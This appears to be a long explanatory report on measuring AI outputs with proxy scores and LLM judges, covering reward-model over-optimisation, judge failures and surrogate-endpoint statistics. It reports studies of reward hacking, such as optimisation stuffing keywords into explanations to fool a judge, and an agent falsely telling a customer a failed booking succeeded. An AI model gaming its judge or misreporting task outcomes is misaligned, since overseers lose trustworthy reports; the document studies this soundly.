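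A model's match to the doctors' choices doesn't show that the doctors chose well. Raters can misunderstand the task or let a pleasant manner sway them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) mentions an earlier project in which training on labellers' preferences produced summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor.

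The developer may next use the model to compare a new system with the old ones. The comparison is fair only if the model's errors don't favour either side. A bias towards long answers would hardly have affected the 80% if the old systems all wrote about 100 words, but it would still help a new system that writes 300.

Choosing among several answers to one question is harder, because the answers may be close in quality. If many pairs in the doctors' sample included a plainly bad answer, the 80% figure is weak evidence that the model can make this kind of choice.

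Training is the most demanding use because the system may learn to write answers unlike any the doctors rated. As in the essay-grading example, an error too rare to affect the 80% figure much could then appear in every answer.

### Training on word overlap and on human preferences

Before reward models became common, researchers trained text systems on automatic scores. Gehrmann describes how they rewarded translation, captioning and summarising systems for word overlap, using measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, and how the systems learned to write clumsy text that scored highly. Later scores based on meaning reduced the problem, because systems could no longer score as well by producing the right words without writing fluently.

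Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, compared ROUGE with a reward model. They used posts from the website Reddit whose writers had added their own short summaries, and they hired labellers to compare pairs of summaries of the same post. The labellers made about 65,000 comparisons. The reward model gives each summary a score r, and fitting it means choosing scores that make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the formula

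probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A scores 1 point more than B, for example, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a summariser to score highly. They subtracted a penalty from the score for moving away from the original summariser, partly to keep the new one's summaries similar to those the reward model had learned from.

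To test how far a summariser could be optimised against the reward model, the researchers trained several with penalties of different strengths and asked labellers to compare their summaries with the Reddit writers' own. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Most later studies of this effect have lacked human judgements.

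When Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE to pick the best of n summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model. A measure can also stop working just because the outputs have changed, even when nobody is optimising it. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from summarisers that had learned by copying human summaries, but on only about 50% of pairs from the summariser trained on human preferences, which is no better than chance. The reward model still agreed with labellers on 62% of the second kind of pair.

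### A law for over-optimisation

Measuring the rise and fall precisely would take a very large number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they selected outputs that a small model scored highly, or trained another model to produce such outputs, and scored the results with the gold model.

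They expressed optimisation pressure as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the original system's outputs and the optimised ones. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If R is the gain in the gold score, they found that

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. In the first formula, α is how fast the target improves at first, and β determines how quickly the improvement fades. The slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks. The gain returns to zero at twice that distance. The next table uses α = 1 and β = 0.2.

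| d | KL divergence | Outputs compared (n) | Gain in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

The target peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting value at d = 5. With best-of-n, the target is only 0.05 lower when a developer compares 22,000 outputs per question instead of 1,400, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. The computation needed to generate that many outputs therefore gives some protection. Training lacks this protection because each step starts from the system that the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

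For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that value of d. Gao and colleagues warn that this formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They also found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger d than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same d does not mean the same optimization pressure in both methods.

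They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted results up to n = 60,000 well. Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. Adding a penalty on KL divergence did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance, so in this experiment it acted like stopping training early.

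In the earlier model with normal, independent errors, the target never fell. Gao and colleagues make the same point and conclude that their reward models must have had errors of some other kind. But their experiment doesn't show how far a reward model's scores depart from people's judgments, because the gold standard was itself a reward model, built on the same GPT-3 design as the small ones. Its labels were always consistent, and it may have shared faults with the small models that a human reader would have noticed. Stiennon and colleagues' results with human labellers support the general shape of the curve but not any particular values of α and β.

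### Later versions of the experiment

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train a language model directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits them. The formula's error was half that of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence, but a curve quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. The gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for length during training did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

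Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the amount of rating data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

The first limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the developer has no information about the rest. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 2M outputs averages at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean, by the bound given earlier for the highest of n draws. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Letting K grow faster than log M does not increase the achievable gain and risks over-optimisation.

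Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which fits better. The square root of log M fitted better in tests with larger reward models and error-free labels. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The researchers used the gold model to choose the best n for each reward model, so a developer without a gold standard could easily do worse than these peaks. They leave a test with human preferences to future work.

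A more accurate judge doesn't always give better training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied judges that choose the better of two short stories. Their gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, which matched the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its choices. Some wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges matched the gold standard more often on a fixed set of human-written stories.

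Raychev and colleagues then used each judge to train a writing system. The system wrote two stories for each prompt, and training made it more likely to write stories like the one the judge picked. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the system trained with the less accurate verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model.

In one case, training raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. The writing system that learned from the trained judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501. At the same stage, a system that learned from the untrained judge was at 542. The system that learned from the trained verdict-only judge peaked at 961.

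Because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, these results don't show that reasoning makes judges worse. The gold model was itself a verdict-only judge from the same family, so it may have shared preferences with the judges that did best. A smaller follow-up with a different gold model was inconclusive. Still, developers who pick the judge that is most accurate on a fixed sample may not get the best one to train on.

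### Good correlation and poor choices

A judge can also fail at choosing among outputs, even when nobody trains on its scores. Suppose two answers to an easy question deserve 80 and 90, and two answers to a hard question deserve 20 and 30. A judge gives 85 to both easy answers and 25 to both hard ones. Its scores correlate at 0.99 with the correct ones, but they don't show which answer to either question is better.

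*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder version of this in practice. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Always choosing the highest-scoring answer captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have given over random ones.

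Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference. Agreement on which prompts tend to get good answers raises the overall correlation but doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of the pairs.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs, and cut ties from 60% to 4%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier, and the benefit was less consistent when the judge had to choose among four answers. Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier evaluation, so the percentages are only as reliable as those scores. The difference between the two correlations is still a useful warning, though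 it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to compare systems averaged over many prompts.

### Judges that pass failed work

Language models increasingly carry out tasks, such as booking flights, and report on what they did. The report can be fluent even if the task failed. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 62 simulated customer-service runs whose true outcomes were known from the final state of a database. A judge with general instructions passed a run in which the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded, although the booking system had rejected the payment because the amount didn't add up.

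Quinn and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the judge's instructions, using other runs whose outcomes they knew. The new instructions were to look for evidence such as failed tool calls and unverified orders.

| Judge | Failed runs passed (of 52) | Successful runs passed (of 10) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 9 | 2 | 73% |
| Rewritten instructions | 6 | 2 | 77% |
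| Rule that fails every run | 0 | 0 | 84% |

Quinn and colleagues describe the drop from 9 to 6 as roughly half, but it is a third, and a difference of three runs is too small to show much. On a second benchmark, a shopping simulation, the judges passed 23 and 22 of the 47 failed runs. Neither judge was much use in the customer-service test. The first passed 11 runs and the second passed 8, but only 2 in each group had succeeded. A developer who kept the approved runs would therefore have had a success rate of 18% or 25%, compared with 16% for all the runs. Both judges were small models with 7 billion parameters, and stronger ones may well do better. The accuracy column would mislead a developer about any judge, though, because most of the runs failed and a rule that fails every run gets the highest accuracy.

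A developer might ask a second language model to confirm the first one's verdicts, but this is a weak check if the models make the same mistakes. Gehrmann asked several models whether the source article supported each summary in a large set. None matched the human label more than 74% of the time, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time. By the earlier formula for agreement, both must have contradicted the human label on at least 20% of the summaries, compared with 9% or less if their errors had been independent. Some of those labels may have been wrong, since human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. But a model trained on human judgements of this kind matched the labels more closely than any of the general models, so the labels contained information that the general models missed.

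### Six attempts to repair a judge

When a judge disagrees with experts, an obvious response is to improve its instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports six rounds of such revisions to a judge that rated the quality of 54 software projects from 1 to 5. The judge had been too generous. For robustness, it gave a 4 to a program that would eventually run out of memory and crash, while a human expert gave the program a 1. It also gave a 4 to a program that hid every error, calling its error handling defensive.

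| Round | Change | Exact matches (of 54) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for another kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score instead of after | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of better explanations barely improved the judge's results. The only clear gain came from making the judge give its reasons before its score, so that the reasons could not be written to justify a score already given. This produced three more matches than the first round, and Wahi is a single engineer reporting on one set of projects. Human engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 projects, and a model calibrated to their ratings had labeled the other 39, so the table mostly measures one model's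 agreement with another.

Wahi also found that a judge tuned on the 15 projects with human ratings matched 80% of them but only 52% of the full set, which implies about 41% on the other 39. The tuning had overfitted the judge to its examples, as training can do with any model, so the agreement rate on those examples greatly overestimated agreement on new ones.

The damage was greater when an automatic procedure used a judge's scores to improve another system. In one case, the judge checked whether the system's reasons for flagging a contract clause matched a human reviewer's. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the procedure added an instruction to put them into every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23% to 80%, but the system was no better at finding faulty clauses. In another case, a data error had reversed some of the reviewers' decisions, and the procedure deleted correct tax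 rules from the system's instructions because following them lowered the system's score.

### Experts who disagree about research reports

For long answers, even the expert ratings may be too inconsistent to validate a judge well. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied an LLM judge that grades long reports on computer science questions. The judge averages separate scores for covering the necessary points, staying relevant and citing sources properly. Five experts ranked reports from six systems, three at a time, which gave 600 pairwise comparisons. Two experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of the comparisons, and the judge agreed with an expert on 51.6%.

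These percentages are low partly because experts could declare a tie, and a tie against a preference counted as disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement between experts rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit, but half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most, so they probably gave full credit. Experts also agreed much more when the researchers kept only reports from three systems of clearly different quality. A developer could therefore make the same judge look better by validating it on an easier mix of systems.

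The judge agreed with the experts more closely on the ranking of systems (Kendall's τ of 0.40) than on the ranking of individual reports (0.25). Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, with some adjustment for ties. A system's score averages many reports, which removes some of the noise, as it does with experts' ratings. But a developer who wants to pick the better of two reports, or train on that choice, needs the judge to be right about individual reports.

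Hwang and colleagues also tested whether deeper expertise changes the result. The judge's overall verdict matched the experts' preferences in 65% of 60 comparisons when the experts picked questions near their own field, and in 57% of 75 comparisons when they wrote questions about topics they knew intimately. The researchers conclude that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. This is plausible, but with so few comparisons the gap could easily be due to chance, and the questions and one of the systems also changed.

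### Scoring answers against a list of criteria

Another approach replaces a single overall grade with a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer should do. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, doctors wrote criteria for each of 5,000 health conversations, and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets. Gehrmann notes that developers now also use rubrics to supply training rewards. A rubric gives the judge narrower questions than "how good is this answer?" and lets developers see why an answer lost marks.

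A rubric can still leave things out, as in Neth's model of omitted features. Suppose a rubric gives an answer about chest pain 5 points for urging emergency care, 3 for naming the warning signs and 2 for asking about medication. An answer that does all three but also recommends a dangerous dose scores 10 out of 10, unless another criterion penalizes dangerous doses.

Hwang and colleagues' results include a test of this kind of score, although language models wrote the criteria. The judge's coverage score put two reports in the same order as experts' ratings of how well each report covered what they expected in about 60% of comparisons. It matched the experts' overall preferences in only 25% of comparisons in the two smaller samples and 47% in the main one. With ties allowed, guessing would match about a third. The judge was therefore measuring something like coverage, but coverage was a poor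 guide to which report the experts preferred.

If an AI system that answers health questions scores higher on a rubric after training on similar criteria, it has probably learned to meet those criteria more often. That doesn't necessarily mean its answers are better. To find out, doctors could compare answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric or knowing which version wrote each answer.

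### Gains that people could and could not see

Training on a reward model can still improve a model's work by a wide margin before over-optimisation sets in, as Stiennon and colleagues showed. Their labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the Reddit writers' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitating those summaries, the figure was 43%. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the reward model, it was about 70%, or about 65% after the researchers adjusted for its longer summaries. That model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although it had been trained only on Reddit posts.

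The reward model helped because it removed the limit set by the human references. A labeller can recognise a summary that is better than the reference, and the reward model passes that preference on to the summariser. It also passed on some bias towards length. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the shorter version higher 63% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time.

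Stiennon and colleagues worked under favourable conditions. Their labellers were not specialists, but anyone can read a short post and check whether a summary is faithful to it. The researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions and monitored their work. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The researchers also collected new comparisons as the summariser changed, so later reward models were trained on its newer outputs. Few of these conditions hold when a judge's instructions stay fixed and the subject is hard for raters to check.

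Raters can miss large differences in what models can do. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open language models trained on the outputs of stronger commercial ones, such as ChatGPT. The imitators improved in style and in following instructions but still fell short in factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble telling them from the originals despite these differences. A reward model fitted to such ratings would score the style highly and give little extra credit for the knowledge the imitators lacked.

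Imitating a stronger model can pass on ability as well as style. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming after training on worked solutions from its R1 model. The solutions included the steps as well as the final answers, which gave the smaller models more to learn from. This evidence of improvement is stronger than crowd workers' impressions because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests.

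## Testing whether a similarity score still tracks the target

A program can check the answer to a mathematical problem at once, but a hospital may wait years to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Drug researchers face the same delay, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint, which responds sooner than the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks. A similarity score stands in for its target in much the same way, so the methods medical statisticians use to judge surrogates also apply to it.

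### The CAST trial and the surrogate paradox

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. People with more of these beats are more likely to die, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the beats would improve survival, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992). The trial enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned each to a drug or a placebo.

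Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, made patients more likely to die, though researchers who had counted only extra beats would have concluded that both drugs worked. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

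Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment harms patients even though it improves a surrogate associated with better health. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, points out that this can occur even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) adds that it can occur even when improving the surrogate causes better health on average.

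The paradox can arise in several ways. A treatment may do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate. For example, new mole-labeling software could match the dermatologist more often but present its answers so confidently that doctors stop ordering biopsies. Something else may drive both the surrogate and the outcome, as sharp photographs raised both agreement and accuracy in the earlier example. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate only in people for whom the improvement makes no difference. For example, an update might make the software match a correct dermatologist on 10 more harmless moles but 2 fewer melanomas. Agreement would rise by 8 moles, but patients would be worse off, even though matching the dermatologist helps patients on average because it matters a great deal for melanomas.

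### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a surrogate should allow a valid test of whether treatments differ on the true outcome. For this, he required the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome. He also required that, among patients with the same surrogate history, the risk of the outcome not depend on the treatment. All of the treatment's effect on the outcome must then show up in the surrogate.

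In expert matching, the systems take the place of treatments, and the second requirement becomes

P(G | M, system) = P(G | M).

An evaluator who knows an output's similarity score should learn nothing more about the target from finding out which system produced the output. Agreement can easily fail this test. The next table compares the mole system from the first example with a second system that agrees with the same dermatologist equally often.

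| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the dermatologist | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Right when it matches her | 84 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Right when it differs from her | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The first system's disagreements with the dermatologist are probably errors, while the second's are probably corrections of her errors. The agreement score counts both the same way, so it doesn't reflect the eight-point difference in accuracy.

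Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Agreement with a dermatologist might likewise be a fair way to rank five systems of similar design, but not a sixth that learned from biopsies.

The criterion is hard to meet, as one of Prentice's examples shows. Researchers wanted to evaluate breast cancer screening by counting advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without an advanced cancer had almost no risk of dying from the disease. It would also have to be narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer faced the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition helps with the first condition but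 makes the second harder to meet.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls it conceptually important but of limited practical use. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that meeting the criterion doesn't prove that the surrogate causes the outcome, because the criterion ignores causes that the two share.

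An invalid score can also pass the test because the sample is small. A score passes when the evaluator finds no difference between systems, and a small sample seldom reveals one. In the table, one system was right on 2 of its 10 mismatches and the other on 6 of its 10. If they were equally good on mismatches, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in six. A hospital that had paid for 100 biopsies could therefore have accepted agreement as valid for these two systems.

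### Adjudicating only the disagreements

An evaluator can compare a system with an expert without checking every case because, as shown earlier, only the cases where they differ can make one more accurate than the other:

p − q = share of cases where only the system is right − share where only the expert is right.

In a disagreement audit, independent adjudicators judge only the cases where the system and the expert disagree. Suppose a system and a dermatologist each name the skin condition in 1,000 photographs, and they differ on 120. The adjudicators see both answers in random order and don't know who gave which. They find the system alone right in 75 cases, the dermatologist alone right in 30, and neither right in 15. The system is 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the dermatologist, since (75 − 30)/1,000 = 0.045.

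The standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where n is the number of cases and b and c are the numbers that only the system and only the expert got right. Here it is about 1 point, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 6.5 points. When very few cases produce disagreement, the audit can't reliably show which is more accurate. Quinn and colleagues compared two judges of customer-service runs that gave different verdicts on only three runs. The judge with rewritten instructions was right all three times, but the significance test gave a p-value of 0.248, about the chance that three coin tosses all land the same way.

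The audit takes 120 adjudications instead of 1,000. It measures the difference in accuracy between the system and the dermatologist, but not how accurate either is, because it misses the mistakes they share. To estimate how many there are, the evaluator could check a random 100 of the 880 matches. If 5 were wrong, there would be about 44 shared mistakes, and accuracy would be about 91% for the system and 87% for the dermatologist. But 5 wrong in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%, so both accuracy figures could be several points off.

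Hiding who gave which answer doesn't help if the adjudicators have learned the expert's mistakes. Suppose dermatologists tend to mistake an early skin cancer for eczema, and the adjudicators therefore side with the dermatologist in 40 of the 75 cases that only the system got right. They credit the system with 35 cases and the dermatologist with 70, so the system looks 3.5 points less accurate when it is 4.5 points more accurate. Each wrong ruling moves the result by 0.2 points because it takes a case from the system and gives it to the dermatologist, so 23 of them would be enough to reverse the conclusion.

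To check whether adjudicators are biased toward the expert, the evaluator can order biopsies for 30 randomly chosen disagreements and compare the results with the adjudicators' rulings. If the adjudicators side with the expert more often than the biopsy results support the expert, adding adjudicators with the same training won't help. Where no physical test exists, the audit can only compare one expert opinion with another.

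The audit also counts every mistake equally, although missing a melanoma is far worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital may want to weight each disagreement by its consequences. For essays or driving routes, reviewing only disagreements no longer saves work, because two outputs nearly always differ. Evaluators then need to compare quality blindly on a sample of all cases.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few true outcomes

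Suppose an LLM judge scores 10,000 of a system's answers to patients, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average is 0.80. Doctors grade a random 200 of these answers, and their grades average 0.06 below the judge's scores for the same answers. The corrected estimate is 0.74. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference:

estimate = average judge score on all outputs + average of (true grade − judge score) on the graded sample.

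The correction removes the judge's average bias, however bad the judge is, as long as the graded answers are a random sample of the same outputs. A better judge makes the estimate more precise. If the doctors' grades and the judge's scores both have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the gaps between the grade and the score for each answer have a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% margin of error is about 0.021. With the doctors' 200 grades alone, it would be 0.035, and matching the smaller margin without the judge would take about 530 grades. If the gaps vary as much as the grades themselves, using the judge doesn't reduce the number of grades needed.

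This method needs a new set of grades for every system. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, try to reuse one set. They take true labels for one system's answers and fit a curve that converts a judge score into the expected true label. The curve can also account for an answer's length, since judges often favour long answers. They then use the curve to estimate the average true label for other systems. The estimate is right for a new system only if the curve's errors on that system's answers average zero. This is a weaker condition than Prentice's, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing the condition on 50 to 200 labelled answers from each new system. If a system fails, they advise recalibrating or declining to report its average.

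The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The curve came from a 70-billion-parameter language model and was applied to a second run of the same model, the same model with different instructions, a larger model, and a version told to give poor, confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and the "true" labels came from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much.

With true labels for 5% of the prompts, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly, at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Over all the sample sizes tried, it ranked 94% of pairs correctly, only slightly better than the uncorrected judge's 91%. The confidence intervals improved much more. The best method's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected judge's never did.

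Three of the new systems passed the test. The unhelpful one failed because the curve overrated its answers by an average of 0.31. The same judge score meant a worse answer from this system than from a helpful one. Landesberg and Narayan say the ranking remained valid, which fits the overall results but not their figures for this system. Its corrected value of about 0.48 implies about 0.79 before correction, higher than the roughly 0.75 they give for the others. They also found a less artificial failure in a programming test, where GPT-4o mini graded its own code and overrated it by 0.065.

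GPT-5 supplied the true labels, so the experiment shows that a cheap model can predict an expensive one's grades, but not how well the method would predict doctors' grades or patients' health. The test for new systems can also miss biases large enough to matter. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error is about 0.055 with 50 labels and 0.028 with 200. A judge that favours one system by 0.02 would usually pass, even though leading systems may differ by no more than that. Calibration at the 5% rate took about 250 labels, and testing four more systems would take another 200 to 800. Collecting that many labels is cheap with GPT-5 but would be expensive with specialists.

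The sample used for calibration must also have the same mix of cases as the outputs it corrects. In a separate test on pairs of answers, the first answer won about half the time. When Landesberg and Narayan calibrated on a sample where it won only 30% of the time, their estimate was off by 0.14. An older formula for pass-or-fail verdicts was hardly affected:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

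If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of outputs, the true pass rate is 50%. The formula for this correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and it discards the judge's finer scores. When the samples matched, the formula's margin of error was about nine times as large as that of the newer method.

### Checking the order among the best systems

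Correcting a system's average score with a steadily rising curve doesn't help much with choosing among its outputs, because such a curve never ranks a lower-scoring output above a higher-scoring one. When Landesberg calibrated five judges this way, their correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23% on average, but the gain from using them to choose answers barely changed.

Easy comparisons in an evaluation can make a judge look good. In Landesberg's main test, adding a deliberately unhelpful system raised the judge's correlation with the reference scores from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the possible improvement from 21% to 67%. The judge was no better at telling the good systems apart. In a pilot with only 24 prompts, where all the candidate answers came from one system, the correlation was 0.70 but the judge captured 2% of the possible improvement. Developers who use a score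 to choose among final candidates should therefore test it on such candidates.

The correlation will usually be lower there even if nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a score and its target have a linear relationship with a correlation r across all systems, and the error around the line is equally large everywhere. If the scores of the finalists are only u times as spread out as those of the whole field, the correlation among the finalists is

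r · u / √(1 − r² + r² · u²).

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, the correlation falls to about 0.53. The score is as accurate as before, but the differences between the systems are smaller. This may partly explain why the driving benchmark's correlation with closed-loop performance fell from 0.90 to 0.60 among its top five planners. A fall in correlation is therefore weak evidence of over-optimisation, though it does mean the score is less useful for choosing among those systems.

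Detecting a small difference between two good systems takes many cases, but adjudicators need to label only those on which the systems disagree. Suppose the systems are 92% and 93% accurate, and exactly one of them is right in 5% of cases. An evaluator needs about 3,900 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If there are only two possible answers, the systems will disagree on about 200 of them. Testing each system on a separate sample would take nearly 11,000 labeled cases per system. An evaluator who picks the winner from many finalists should measure its accuracy again on new cases, because the winner was probably lucky in the first test.

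### Testing again after each round of optimisation

A developer who keeps optimising a score needs a second measure that isn't used in training, and should compare the two after every round. For example, a hospital might train its mole software to agree with a dermatologist who is right on 92% of moles, and check each version on 500 moles with known biopsy results.

| Round | Agreement with the dermatologist | Accuracy by biopsy |
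|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

In the third round, agreement rises by four points and accuracy falls by two. The hospital could return to the second version or collect new labels for the kinds of mole on which the third version does worse. Unlike the early-stopping rule described earlier, this check does not require the developer to know the angle between the proxy and the target.

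Five hundred moles are too few to be confident about a two-point fall. If the second and third versions label 8% of moles differently, a test needs about 1,600 moles to have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, although only the 125 or so with different labels need a biopsy. A developer who can't afford this after every round can test less often, but will then notice any decline later.

A good second measure comes from a source other than the dermatologist, such as biopsies or later health records. More labels from the same dermatologist would be a poor choice because they contain the mistakes that the system is learning. Even a measure from another source stops being independent if the developer uses it to choose among versions of the system. If 20 versions are all 90% accurate and their sampling errors on 500 moles are independent, the best result will exceed the true accuracy by about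 2.5 points on average. The excess is usually smaller when the versions share the same test moles, but an unbiased final figure still requires cases that nobody has used before.

Training outputs that score higher than any that experts have labelled are a warning sign that can be spotted without measuring outcomes. Nobody has checked whether scores that high still track the target. Landesberg and Narayan treat more than 5% of outputs outside the labelled range as a sign of trouble, and they recommend targeted labels for the missing part of the range. An output can also exploit a judge without getting an unusual score, so staying within the range is only weak evidence that the score still tracks the target.

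There is still little direct evidence on how well these checks work under heavy optimisation. Landesberg and Narayan did not train any system against their judge, and Landesberg's study of best-of-n excluded repeated optimisation. A system that exploits a judge might be harder to detect than one told to be unhelpful, because training could favour faults that the test sample's graders also miss.

### Late, rare and unobservable outcomes

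All these methods need some true outcomes, and many tasks provide few. A ten-year survival forecast takes ten years to check. Fatal crashes are so rare that using them to compare two good driving systems takes a long time. Someone who follows financial advice never finds out what would have happened with different advice. The value of a long research project may remain disputed for decades.

When outcomes take a long time to arrive, a developer can use the outcomes of earlier systems. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, consider one medical study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new one that measured only the surrogate. They ask how likely the paradox is in the new study if the relationship between the two measures has changed by a plausible amount. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework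 for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, use several completed studies to decide how much change is plausible.

As a simplified example, suppose ten earlier updates to a system each raised its similarity score by about the same amount, and patients' outcomes later improved by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between updates. If the new update comes from the same normal distribution, the chance that it harms patients is about 9%. This estimate depends on the new update resembling the old ones, so it would be of little use for the first update trained directly on the score.

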